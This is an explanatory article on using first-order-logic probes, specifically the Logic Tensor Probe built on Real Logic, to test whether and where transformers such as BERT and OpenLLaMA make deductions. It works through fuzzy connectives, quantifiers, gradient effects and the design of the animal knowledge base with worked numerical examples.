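# Detecting and locating logical deductions in transformer layers with first-order-logic probes

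## What it means for a language model to make a deduction inside its layers

A language model that processes the sentence "Gordon is a German Shepherd" has, in principle, the information to conclude that Gordon is a carnivore. The sentence supplies the breed, and the model's training text very probably supplied the fact that German Shepherds are carnivores. First-order-logic probes test whether the model draws that conclusion internally and, if so, at what depth in the network. Such a probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a language model while keeping the model's weights frozen. They then score how well those activations satisfy a set of logical formulas. *Probing LLMs for logical reasoning* (Manigrasso, Schouten and colleagues, 2024) introduced the leading example, the Logic Tensor Probe, and is the source of the Gordon example.

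If a model correctly answers "yes" when asked whether Gordon is a carnivore, that is only weak evidence that it made the deduction inside its layers. Language models can produce text that resembles reasoning with little reasoning behind it, which is the concern Manigrasso and colleagues start from. The answer also doesn't show where in the network the deduction happened, or whether any of it happened before the question was asked. The case of interest here is one where the model has only the statement about Gordon's breed and no question about carnivores. Predicting words does not obviously require the conclusion at that point, so whether the network contains it is an open empirical question.

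### The deduction written out

First-order logic represents things separately from their properties and relations. A constant, such as *gordon*, names one thing. A predicate stands for a property or a relation. For example, Carnivore(gordon) means that Gordon is a carnivore, and isOfClass(gordon, germanShepherd) relates Gordon to a breed. Variables such as *x* stand for unspecified things, and quantifiers specify how many things a statement covers, with ∀x meaning "for every x" and ∃x meaning "for at least one x". Connectives combine or modify statements, and include ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not") and → ("if … then"). Gordon's case can be written in four lines of this notation.

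1. GermanShepherd(gordon) (premise)
2. ∀x (GermanShepherd(x) → Carnivore(x)) (premise)
3. GermanShepherd(gordon) → Carnivore(gordon) (from 2)
4. Carnivore(gordon) (from 1 and 3)

Line 3 applies universal instantiation, the rule that whatever holds for everything holds for any particular thing. Line 4 applies modus ponens, the rule that B follows from A and A → B.

A → B is weaker than the English "if" suggests, because it is false only when A is true and B is false. For a goldfish, GermanShepherd(x) is false, so the implication is true regardless of what goldfish eat. This matters when scoring a classifier on rules, because a classifier that never recognises a German Shepherd always satisfies line 2.

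Rules like these are sound, meaning that no deduction leads from true premises to a false conclusion (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Classical Logic*). The premises themselves can still be false. If a model had picked up the rule that German Shepherds are herbivores and concluded that Gordon, a German Shepherd, is a herbivore, it would have made a valid deduction. A model that labels every animal a carnivore would be right about Gordon without deducing anything. A correct conclusion is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a deduction, so the evidence has to come from how the conclusion depends on the premises.

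Line 1 is in the input, but line 2 can only come from what the model learned in training, in whatever form its weights store it.

### Where in a transformer the conclusion could appear

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Manigrasso and colleagues worked with two transformers, BERT-large and OpenLLaMA-7b, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA. BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, while OpenLLaMA-7b has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

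Each layer contains several attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network. An attention head moves information between token positions. It compares a query vector from the receiving position with key vectors from the positions it can attend to, converts the resulting scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of those positions' value vectors. The MLP processes each position separately, projecting its vector into a larger space, applying a nonlinear function and projecting the result back.

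Neither component replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, and with a normalisation step left out, layer $\ell$ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

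The hidden state $h_\ell$ is a token's original vector plus everything that the attention heads and MLPs have added to it up to layer $\ell$. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. *VISIT* (2023), a paper on visualising the flow of information through transformers, likewise defines the hidden state as the value of the stream for a given token after a given layer.

Attention heads and MLPs might carry out Gordon's deduction as follows, though this is only a hypothesis. "Shepherd" alone could mean a person with sheep, so an attention head has to bring "German" to the position of "Shepherd" before an MLP there can register the breed. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar process in which heads bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together and an MLP then strengthens a feature for the landmark. A later MLP could add whatever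 the weights associate with the breed, including "carnivore", and a later head could carry that to another position where the model uses it. A head in a given layer can draw only on what other positions hold at that same depth, so a step that depends on another step's result has to come later in the stack.

BERT and OpenLLaMA differ in which tokens an attention head can draw on. BERT is an encoder, so every token can receive information from every other token. OpenLLaMA is a left-to-right decoder, which predicts the next token from those before it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes the lower triangular attention mask used in such models, which lets a token receive information only from itself and earlier tokens. In "Gordon is a German Shepherd", OpenLLaMA's hidden states at "Gordon" therefore cannot contain the breed at any layer, because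 it comes later in the sentence. The conclusion can appear at "Shepherd" at the earliest, whereas in BERT it could appear at any token, including "Gordon". Locating a deduction therefore requires searching token positions as well as layers.

### Probes, one layer at a time

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers carries no labels. To find out what information it holds, researchers use a probe. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, describes it as a classifier $g$ that maps the representation $f_l(x)$ of an input $x$ at layer $l$ to some property $z$. The simplest version is linear:

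$$\hat{z} = \mathrm{softmax}(W f_l(x) + b),$$

where training adjusts only $W$ and $b$. The language model stays as it was.

The basic procedure is short. Collect sentences and label each with the property of interest, for instance whether the animal in it is a carnivore. Run the frozen model on all of them and store the hidden states at every layer. Train a separate probe for each layer on part of the data and test it on sentences that the probe has not met. The result is a curve of held-out scores against depth. Manigrasso and colleagues followed this pattern, with a more elaborate probe, and hoped that the curves would reveal an order of events: if the model reasons deductively, they argue, different statements should score best at different depths. (Their printed example has "Gordon is a German Shepherd" peaking deeper than "Gordon is a dog", which is odd, since a conclusion drawn from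 a premise ought to appear after it.)

The scores on such a curve are meaningful only when compared with baselines. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high depends on what a trivial guesser would score and what a probe would score on a randomised copy of the model. Several groups have run the second comparison and found that probes can decode a good deal of information even from random features.

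### Four claims behind one score

Suppose the carnivore probe does well at some layer, against sensible baselines. It is tempting to report that the model has deduced that Gordon is a carnivore. That sentence contains at least four claims:

1. The conclusion is decodable from the hidden states.
2. The model computed the conclusion, and not the probe.
3. The model derived it from the premises and did not recall it.
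4. The model uses it.

The held-out score measures decodability only if the input does not already contain the answer. When Manigrasso and colleagues tested for the broader animal group, they gave the model "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is Carnivorous". That sentence states the conclusion, so a probe can succeed by picking it up from there. The running case stops at "Shepherd" for this reason. A low score can also mislead, because the information may be present under a different description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 62 to 75% when they had to tell black pieces from white, but 99% at the fourth layer when the labels were "mine" and "yours" instead.

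A high probe score, even on a clean input, doesn't show whether the model or the probe made the deduction. Suppose the hidden state encodes the breed but nothing about carnivores. A probe with enough capacity, trained on enough labelled breeds, can still learn to map German Shepherds to "carnivore". Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that can be computed from a representation and one that is encoded in it. This distinction matters for logical probes because the training statements in the 2024 paper include "German Shepherd is a Carnivore", so the probe could have learned the rule from its own examples. Separating the model's contribution from the probe's requires controls that measure how much the probe can learn with little or no help from the representation.

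Even if the model put "carnivore" into the hidden state, it may have done so by association. German Shepherds appear in training text alongside dogs, meat and teeth, so the phrase alone may be enough to evoke these associations, whatever the sentence says about Gordon. "Gordon is afraid of German Shepherds" might then make "carnivore" just as decodable, although nothing about Gordon's own diet follows from it. Manigrasso and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the model could be recalling a stored association, and they do not treat a successful probe as proof of reasoning in every case. The boundary between recall and derivation is blurry, because a dependable mapping from breeds to groups is arguably how a network would store line 2 of the deduction. In a derivation, however, the conclusion would attach to Gordon and change when the premises change. Evidence for derivation has to come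 from inputs on which it would produce different results from recall, such as sentences with invented animals and invented rules.

The last claim is that later computation uses the representation. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation, where a feature becomes decodable, from its use, where later computation depends on the feature to produce the output, and they note that probing alone cannot establish use. Belinkov's review includes evidence both for and against the use of decodable features. Giulianelli and colleagues altered hidden states with the help of a probe for the number of a verb's subject, and the model's performance improved on examples that test agreement. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as part of speech from the hidden states and found that removing a highly decodable property can do little damage to the model's predictions. For Gordon,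 the evidence would come from changing the part of the hidden state that the probe relies on and checking whether the model's continuation changes accordingly.

Evidence for one of these four claims is not evidence for the next. For example, a model might recall, rather than derive, that German Shepherds are carnivores and use that fact in the next sentence. It might also derive the conclusion about Gordon and not use it. Lee and colleagues add that a claim about a representation is well defined only for a stated model, location, feature and dataset. This restriction applies to all four claims, so a finding about animals at one layer of BERT can't be generalized to deduction in language models.

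### Why use a logical probe

A deduction relates several labels, but an ordinary classifier tests only one. Suppose one classifier predicts the breed, another predicts whether the animal is a carnivore, and each is right on 90 of 100 sentences about German Shepherds. The rule "if German Shepherd, then carnivore" could fail on anywhere from zero to ten of those sentences, depending on how many errors the two classifiers share. A knowledge base, which is a set of logical formulas, states the rule explicitly, so researchers can score the rule itself. They can also train the probe on simple statements and test it on formulas that combine them, or write new facts and rules for whatever kind of inference interests them, which is the use Manigrasso and colleagues envisage. Their probe uses Logic Tensor Networks, a framework in which Serafini and d'Avila Garcez (2016) gave formulas truth values anywhere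 between 0 and 1. If the probe gets both labels right, however, the rule is satisfied no matter how the model arrived at the two facts. A satisfied rule therefore shows that the labels are consistent but doesn't show whether the model inferred one from the other.

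## How first-order logic is made differentiable

In classical logic, the rule that German Shepherds are carnivores is either true or false, which makes it hard to use when training a neural network. Training usually works by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect a score, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. If the score can only be 0 or 1, most tiny changes in the weights don't affect it, so gradient descent has no direction in which to shift them. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez avoided this problem with Real Logic, a version of first-order logic in which every formula has a truth degree between 0 and 1, which they interpret as a degree of confidence that the formula is true.

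A Logic Tensor Network is a neural network that learns to satisfy a knowledge base written in Real Logic. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2022) describes these networks more fully, and the Logic Tensor Probe follows that account closely.

### From symbols to vectors

In ordinary logic, an interpretation specifies what each constant names and which things each predicate is true of. Real Logic instead uses a grounding, which assigns a vector to each constant and a function to each predicate. The function takes vectors and returns a truth degree from 0 to 1. It is usually a small neural network whose last step maps the output into that range. For example, the grounding of *gordon* might be a vector of 1,024 numbers. If the network for Carnivore returns 0.9 for that vector, Carnivore(gordon) has a truth degree of 0.9.

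A Logic Tensor Network grounds each variable as a finite list of vectors, one for each example, and the same vector can appear more than once. ∀x therefore covers only the examples in the list, whereas in classical logic it covers everything in the domain, observed or not. During training the list is often a small random batch (Manigrasso and colleagues used batches of 128 sentences), so the same formula can have different truth degrees on two batches even if no weight has changed. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) point out in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* that the calculation is no longer sound when it relies on samples in this way.

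A formula with two variables normally covers every combination of their values. This is a problem when one variable stands for examples and the other for their labels. For example, given three sentences about a German Shepherd, a cheetah and a saiga, and their three labels, the formula ∀x∀y isOfClass(x, y) covers nine pairs. Six of these are false, such as the cheetah with the label "saiga", so a network could satisfy the formula only by putting every animal in every class.

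Badreddine and colleagues solved this with diagonal quantification, written ∀Diag(x, y), which pairs the first example with the first label, the second with the second, and so on. It is called diagonal because these pairs lie along the diagonal of the grid of all combinations. In a batch of 128 sentences, ∀Diag covers 128 pairs, while the ordinary quantifiers would cover 16,384. All the training formulas that Manigrasso and colleagues list for their animal data use ∀Diag. For instance, ∀Diag(*obj*, *g*) isOfClass(*obj*, *g*) requires each sentence's object to belong to the class in that sentence's own label, which is ordinary supervised classification written as a logical formula.

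### Connectives as arithmetic

Each connective becomes a function of truth degrees. With $a$ for the truth degree of A and $b$ for that of B, Manigrasso and colleagues use

$$\neg A:\; 1-a, \qquad\qquad A \to B:\; 1-a+ab.$$

The formula on the right, the Reichenbach implication, gives the classical results when its inputs are 0 or 1 and intermediate values when they are in between. Suppose the networks for GermanShepherd and Carnivore return 0.9 and 0.2 for Gordon. The rule then has a truth degree of 1 − 0.9 + 0.18 = 0.28, which is low, as it should be. If the GermanShepherd network returns 0.1 instead and Carnivore stays at 0.2, the truth degree rises to 1 − 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.92. Networks that have learned nothing and return 0.5 for both predicates still give the rule 0.75, which matters for interpreting the published scores on implications.

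Manigrasso and colleagues use long conjunctions as test formulas on the animal data, but their appendix doesn't name the function they use for "and". The usual candidates are all t-norms. A t-norm is a function of two truth degrees that gives the same result however its inputs are ordered or grouped, never falls when an input rises, and leaves a truth degree unchanged when the other input is 1. The table below compares three common t-norms. Its middle rows use the lengths of the test formulas, which join five statements for "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and nine for the sentences that add his diet or habitat.

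| | Minimum (Gödel) | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ∧ B | min(a, b) | ab | max(a + b − 1, 0) |
| Five statements, each at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Nine statements, each at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| A ∧ A, with A at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| A ∧ ¬A, with A at 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The choice of function has a large effect on scores. The product and Łukasiewicz functions can give a formula a lower score just for being longer, even if the network assigns every part the same confidence, while under the minimum, length alone has no effect.

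The product is the most likely choice, because it belongs to the same family as the Reichenbach implication. The product's counterpart for "or" is $a+b-ab$. In classical logic A → B is equivalent to ¬A ∨ B, and replacing $a$ with $1-a$ in the formula for "or" gives $(1-a)+b-(1-a)b = 1-a+ab$, which is the Reichenbach implication. Badreddine and colleagues also recommend using these operators together. This is only an inference from the operators that the appendix does name.

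### "Every" as a strict average

A classical ∀ statement is false if it has a single counterexample. The most direct equivalent for truth degrees is to take the minimum over all examples. Van Krieken and colleagues explain that this works badly in training because only the example with the lowest truth degree receives a gradient, and that example may be a genuine exception to the rule. When they trained a handwritten-digit classifier with logical rules, using the minimum gave an accuracy of 86.6%, compared with 95.2% without any rules.

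Logic Tensor Networks use a kind of average that gives more weight to failures:

$$\forall:\quad 1-\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-a_i)^p\right)^{1/p}.$$

Here $1-a_i$ is the distance of example $i$ from full truth, and $p$ controls how heavily large distances count. Manigrasso and colleagues set $p=2$, so the result is one minus the root-mean-square distance. Suppose a formula has truth degrees of 1, 1 and 0.4 on three examples. The distances are 0, 0 and 0.6, and their squares average 0.12. The square root of 0.12 is 0.346, so the truth degree of the quantified formula is 0.654. With $p=1$ the result is the plain average, 0.8. With $p=10$ it is 0.462, and as $p$ grows it approaches the minimum, 0.4.

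Van Krieken and colleagues reached 96.2% on the digits with $p=2$, almost matching the 96.3% of their best universal quantifier, which adds up the logarithms of the truth degrees. The averaging formula is still in use, for example in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026).

However, the result no longer means "every". According to Badreddine and colleagues, a low $p$ in effect means that a formula holds for some examples, and a higher $p$ that it holds for most. A rule that holds fully for 99 animals and fails completely for one is false in classical logic, but with $p=2$ its truth degree is 0.9. A rule with a truth degree of 0.9 on each of the hundred animals gets the same score, so a satisfaction score of 0.9 can result from either one clear counterexample or slight uncertainty everywhere.

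### Training as satisfaction

With these functions in place, every formula in a knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ has a truth degree that depends on the network's weights $\theta$. Training looks for the weights that make the formulas as true as possible overall:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \operatorname*{SatAgg}_{\phi\in\mathcal{K}}\ \mathcal{G}_{\theta}(\phi).$$

$\mathcal{G}_{\theta}(\phi)$ is the truth degree of formula $\phi$ under the current weights, and SatAgg combines the truth degrees of all the formulas into one number. Gradient descent minimises the loss, which is one minus that number. *LTNtorch* (2024) describes the software library behind the Logic Tensor Probe. The library converts each formula into a graph of arithmetic operations so that gradients can be calculated automatically.

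Badreddine and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier for points in a square, where points near the centre are positive examples. The knowledge base has only two formulas, which state that A holds for every positive example and ¬A holds for every negative one. Labelled data thus enters the logic as facts, and general rules can be added beside them. Suppose the network returns 0.6 for all the positive points and 0.4 for all the negative ones. With a threshold of 0.5, it classifies every point correctly, but each formula has a truth degree of only 0.6. It therefore makes no sense to compare satisfaction with accuracy, because they measure different things.

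Training a Logic Tensor Network doesn't require a consistent knowledge base. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez used an example about fourteen people in which *a* smokes, *a*'s friend *b* doesn't, and a rule states that friends of smokers smoke. These statements can't all be true in classical logic. Training searches for the grounding that satisfies them as far as possible, which may lower the truth degree of a fact, the rule, or both.

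### What a gradient does to a broken rule

A → B can become truer in two ways: B can rise or A can fall. Differentiating $1-a+ab$ shows how gradient descent divides the work between them:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial a}(1-a+ab)=b-1,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial b}(1-a+ab)=a.$$

The derivative with respect to $b$ is never negative, so training raises the truth value of the conclusion, more strongly the truer the premise is. This resembles modus ponens. The derivative with respect to $a$ is never positive, so training also lowers the truth value of the premise, more strongly the falser the conclusion is. This resembles modus tollens, the classical rule that if A → B is true and B is false, A must be false. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) counts this match with classical inference rules as an advantage of the Reichenbach implication.

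Training makes both changes at once, which is a problem. In the Gordon example, GermanShepherd is 0.9 and Carnivore is 0.2. The derivatives are −0.8 and 0.9, so training lowers GermanShepherd almost as fast as it raises Carnivore. If training moved the two truth degrees directly, in very small steps, $a^2-(1-b)^2$ would stay at its starting value of 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, because the two changes cancel in its derivative. By the time Carnivore reached 1, GermanShepherd would have fallen to the square root of 0.17, or about 0.41. The rule would then be fully true, but the network would no longer classify Gordon as a German Shepherd.

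Van Krieken and colleagues give a similar example with the rule that ravens are black. An object that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" can end at about 0.3 and 1. If $a+b$ starts below 1, the premise reaches zero before the conclusion reaches one. For example, if GermanShepherd starts at 0.6 and Carnivore at 0.2, GermanShepherd falls to 0 and Carnivore stops at about 0.47. The rule is then perfectly satisfied, but the network no longer recognises the breed.

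Real training is more complicated than this because it changes weights that many examples share. Labelled facts also help. If the knowledge base contains GermanShepherd(gordon), training penalises any fall in that fact's truth degree. The quantifier doesn't help, because it multiplies both of an example's derivatives by the same number, which changes the speed of the repair but not its direction.

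Lowering the premise is often the right correction. Most things are neither ravens nor black, so if a classifier reports a raven that isn't black, it has more likely mistaken some other object for a raven than misjudged the colour of a real one. Van Krieken and colleagues measured this in experiments on images of digits, where 1% of the images had labels and the rules applied to the rest. One rule was that if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit. With the Reichenbach implication, 9% of the total gradient went to raising conclusions and 91% to lowering premises. The true labels agreed with 98% of the gradient that lowered premises, but with 73% of the gradient that raised conclusions. With an implication that never changes the premise, accuracy fell to 90.5%, which was worse than using no rules.

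A probe's predicates, however, are meant to reflect what the hidden states contain, and a breed detector whose output has dropped to 0.41 to satisfy a rule no longer does that. Manigrasso and colleagues avoid this problem in their experiments by training on labelled facts and introducing implications only at test time. Training a probe on a knowledge base that also contained rules would cause it.

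Other implications also have problems. The Goguen implication equals 1 when $a \le b$ and $b/a$ otherwise, so its gradient is zero on half of the possible inputs and very large when the premise is close to false. Operators also have to be judged in combination. On a task about pairs of digits that add up to nine, van Krieken and colleagues reached 96.1% accuracy with the product conjunction and its matching operators, but only 20.3% when they combined it with a different set. Their most accurate combinations did not obey the usual logical laws.

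### Which classical laws fail

Even the matching set of operators breaks some laws of classical logic. A ∧ A should be equivalent to A, but with the product, A ∧ A has a truth degree of 0.81 when A is at 0.9. Repeating a statement in a formula therefore lowers the score. When A is at 0.5, A ∧ ¬A has a truth degree of 0.25, although it should always be false, and A → A has a truth degree of 0.75, although it should always be true. The minimum keeps A ∧ A equal to A but gives contradictions higher truth degrees than the product does. The Łukasiewicz function gives contradictions a truth degree of 0 but does not keep A ∧ A equal to A.

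Several laws of classical logic still hold. Two negations cancel out, and A → B has the same truth degree as ¬B → ¬A, since replacing $a$ with $1-b$ and $b$ with $1-a$ in the Reichenbach formula gives $1-a+ab$ again.

Rules about a subgroup can fail in a way that matters more for probing. In classical logic, "all German Shepherds are carnivores" can mean either that Carnivore holds for every German Shepherd or that GermanShepherd(x) → Carnivore(x) holds for every animal, and the two are equivalent. Badreddine and colleagues show that they differ in Real Logic. Suppose that only the last two of three animals are German Shepherds, and that Carnivore has truth degrees of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. The average over the two German Shepherds is 0.75. The implication, however, is fully true of the first animal because its premise is false, so the average over all three is (1 + 0.7 + 0.8)/3, or 0.833. Their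 example uses a plain average, but the strict one has the same weakness. With $p=2$, adding 98 animals that are not German Shepherds to the two at 0.7 and 0.8 raises the rule's truth degree to 0.96.

Modus ponens also weakens. Rearranging the Reichenbach formula shows how true B must be, given the truth degree $a$ of A and the truth degree $r$ of the rule A → B:

$$b = 1-\frac{1-r}{a}.$$

If A and A → B both have a truth degree of 1, so does B, as in classical logic. If both have a truth degree of 0.9, B comes out at 0.889. This loss is small, but losses accumulate over several steps. Suppose "Gordon is a German Shepherd", "German Shepherds are dogs" and "dogs are carnivores" each have a truth degree of 0.7. "Gordon is a dog" then comes out at 0.57 and "Gordon is a carnivore" at 0.475. With a threshold of 0.5, "Gordon is a carnivore" counts as false even though all three premises count as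 true.

Badreddine and colleagues define logical consequence with a threshold $q$ between 0.5 and 1. A formula follows from a knowledge base if every grounding that satisfies the knowledge base to at least $q$ also gives the formula a truth degree of at least $q$. With the Reichenbach implication, B doesn't strictly follow from A and A → B under this definition. When both premises have a truth degree of exactly $q$, B has a truth degree of $1-(1-q)/q$, which is always below $q$. This is about 0.89 when $q$ is 0.9, but only 0.33 when $q$ is 0.6.

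The definition also requires checking every grounding that satisfies the knowledge base, but training finds only one. Badreddine and colleagues therefore distinguish between querying a trained network, which means calculating a formula's truth degree under the trained weights, and searching for a counterexample, a grounding that satisfies the knowledge base but not the formula. They call querying somewhat naive as a test of logical consequence, because other groundings might satisfy the knowledge base equally well but give the formula a different truth degree. The Logic Tensor Probe works by querying, so if it gives Carnivore(gordon) a high truth degree, the formula is satisfied under one trained set of predicates but may not follow from the formulas the probe was trained on.

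## How the probe turns hidden states into truth values

As Badreddine and colleagues explain, a Logic Tensor Network can learn the vectors for its constants as well as the functions for its predicates, so training may give the constant *gordon* whatever vector best satisfies the formulas. The Logic Tensor Probe is a probe because it must instead build its vectors from the hidden states that a frozen language model computes for a sentence.

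Manigrasso and colleagues run the frozen model on a sentence and take every token's hidden state at one layer. The probe condenses these into three vectors, for the subject, the action (the verb) and the object. Small MLPs convert the vectors into truth degrees, one for each predicate, and the formula combines these into a single truth degree. Training works as in any Logic Tensor Network, except that the gradients stop at the hidden states, so only the probe changes.

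### Finding the subject, the action and the object

Language models process tokens, but the formulas concern subjects, actions and objects. Earlier probes typically relied on a fixed mapping from tokens to roles. Manigrasso and colleagues have the probe learn the mapping, using the same scaled dot-product attention as a transformer. Each role $r$ has a query vector $q_r$, which starts with random values. Linear maps $K$ and $V$ turn the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ into a key and a value. The vector for the role is then

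$$u_r=\sum_t \alpha_{r,t}\,V h_{\ell,t},\qquad \alpha_{r,t}=\operatorname{softmax}_t\!\left(\frac{q_r^{\top}K h_{\ell,t}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Suppose the object query gives "Shepherd" a score of 4, "German" a score of 2, and the other three words of "Gordon is a German Shepherd" a score of 0. The weights are then 0.84 for "Shepherd", 0.11 for "German" and about 0.015 for each of the others, so the object vector comes mostly from "Shepherd".

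No label marks the object's position. The object query gets its training signal only from the predicates that read the object vector, so training shifts its weights toward whichever tokens make the object's labels easiest to predict, which may not be the object's own tokens. In OpenLLaMA, attention heads can carry Gordon's name forward to "Shepherd", and the subject query's weights might then shift toward "Shepherd" too. "Subject vector" therefore means the vector from which the probe can best identify the subject, wherever in the sentence that information is.

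### From vectors to truth degrees

The network for isOfClass takes the object vector and returns a softmax over all the animal classes. The label *g* is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying the two picks out one number:

$$\mathrm{isOfClass}(obj, g) = g^{\top}\,p(obj).$$

If the network assigns 0.7 to German Shepherd, then isOfClass(*obj*, germanShepherd) has a truth degree of 0.7. The other predicates work the same way. (The appendix by Manigrasso and colleagues also calls the class vectors trainable, and its equations pass the label to the network as a second input, so the actual calculation may be slightly different.)

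Softmax forces the labels' truth degrees to sum to one, so a higher degree for one label leaves less for the others. This works for breeds, since a German Shepherd is not also a cheetah. But a breed and a broader group can both be true of Gordon, so the probe needs separate predicates for them. The output also has no "none of these" option, so an object that belongs to none of the listed groups still gets truth degrees that sum to one across them.

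The number of labels affects the truth degrees before any training. A network that scores all labels equally gives each one a truth degree of about 0.001 when there are 753 classes, and 0.125 when there are eight groups. The number of labels also affects how quickly the network can learn, because the truth degree $p$ of the correct label changes with that label's score at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is initially about 80 times smaller for a class than for a group. The experiments use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the updates and offsets some of this difference.

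### The animal knowledge base

WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups synonyms into sets and links each set to more general ones. Manigrasso and colleagues followed these links from a root to collect two levels of animal categories. The lower level has 753 classes, such as German Shepherd, and the upper level has 8 macroclasses, such as carnivore. The knowledge base also has 271 names for individual animals and 28 habitats.

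The training set contains 6,014 statements, half of them positive. Positive statements take forms such as "Gordon is a German Shepherd", "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" and "German Shepherd lives in a Domestic Environment". On average, each class has at most four positive statements, which is not many for learning to recognise a breed.

Manigrasso and colleagues made the negative half of the examples by swapping subject and object, as in "German Shepherd is a Gordon". These sentences have the wrong structure, whereas "Gordon is a cheetah" would be well formed but false. Swapped sentences can teach the probe about word order, but they don't train it to tell true claims about animals from false ones.

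None of the training formulas contains ¬, so it isn't obvious how the negatives enter the training. They most likely enter through isSubject and isObject, which Manigrasso and colleagues describe as a check that the subject and its complement are in the right order.

The test set uses the same names and classes as the training set, because a predicate only works on labels it was trained on, but it puts them in different sentences. Examples include "Kobe is a cheetah", "Kobe is a carnivore" and the two joined by "and". All the test examples in the paper are positive, so a probe can do well on them without rejecting any false sentences.

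### Seven formulas for training, three for testing

Each training formula applies one predicate to one vector. All seven begin with ∀Diag.

| | Formula | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| φ1 | isOfName(*sub*, *n*) | The subject has the name *n* |
| φ2 | isOfAction(*act*, *v*) | The verb is *v* |
| φ3 | isOfClass(*obj*, *g*) | The object belongs to class *g* |
| φ4 | isOfMacroclass(*obj*, *q*) | The object belongs to macroclass *q* |
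| φ5 | livesInHabitat(*obj*, *h*) | The object goes with habitat *h* |
| φ6 | isSubject(*sub*, *l*) | The subject vector has the role label *l* |
| φ7 | isObject(*obj*, *l*) | The object vector has the role label *l* |

None of these predicates takes both the subject and the object. In ordinary notation, isOfClass(gordon, germanShepherd) relates an animal to its breed, but the probe's isOfClass takes only the object vector, so φ3 holds if the probe identifies the sentence's object as a German Shepherd from that vector. The formulas describe which names and categories fill which roles in a sentence. Gordon is linked to his breed only because both vectors come from the same sentence.

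Three longer formulas appear only at test time. Without the ∀Diag in front, the shortest is

φ8: isOfName(*sub*, *n*) ∧ isSubject(*sub*, *l*) ∧ isOfAction(*act*, *v*) ∧ isOfClass(*obj*, *g*) ∧ isObject(*obj*, *l*).

This represents a sentence like "Gordon is a German Shepherd". For sentences with a second clause, φ9 and φ10 apply these five parts to the first clause and add four more:

φ9 adds: isOfName(*sub₂*, *n*) ∧ isSubject(*sub₂*, *l*) ∧ isOfMacroclass(*obj₂*, *q*) ∧ isObject(*obj₂*, *l*).

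φ10 adds: isOfName(*sub₂*, *n*) ∧ isSubject(*sub₂*, *l*) ∧ livesInHabitat(*obj₂*, *h*) ∧ isObject(*obj₂*, *l*).

Badreddine and colleagues call a query on unseen examples a generalization truth query. The query can be any formula written with the trained predicates, so an analyst can test new combinations without training another probe.

All three test formulas are conjunctions. Under any t-norm, a conjunction is never truer than its least true part, so if the probe is unsure of the breed, all three scores fall. For given vectors, adding the conclusion to the five parts that φ9 shares with φ8 can only lower the score or leave it unchanged.

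### Gordon's sentence, predicate by predicate

For the sentence "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is carnivorous", φ9 has nine parts. The truth degrees below are invented to show how they combine.

| Predicate | Vector it reads | Words the vector should represent | Correct label | Truth degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| isOfName | *sub₁* | first "Gordon" | Gordon | 0.98 |
| isSubject | *sub₁* | first "Gordon" | subject | 0.99 |
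| isOfAction | *act₁* | first "is" | is a | 0.99 |
| isOfClass | *obj₁* | "German Shepherd" | German Shepherd | 0.70 |
| isObject | *obj₁* | "German Shepherd" | object | 0.99 |
| isOfName | *sub₂* | second "Gordon" | Gordon | 0.97 |
| isSubject | *sub₂* | second "Gordon" | subject | 0.99 |
| isOfMacroclass | *obj₂* | "carnivorous" | carnivore | 0.95 |
| isObject | *obj₂* | "carnivorous" | object | 0.99 |

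If the probe computes "and" as a product, the first five parts have a combined truth value of 0.67, and all nine have a combined value of 0.60. Most of the shortfall from 1 comes from the breed. The conclusion about Gordon's diet reduces the result by only 5%.

The macroclass predicate, isOfMacroclass, reads the vector for "carnivorous", the word that states the answer. Its training was similar, since the object vector it reads in "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" should represent "Carnivore". The easiest thing for it to learn is therefore to recognise macroclass names, which is enough for its part of φ9 and requires no knowledge about German Shepherds.

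A query closer to the deduction would give the model only "Gordon is a German Shepherd" and calculate isOfMacroclass(*obj*, carnivore). The existing probe could run this query without a redesign.

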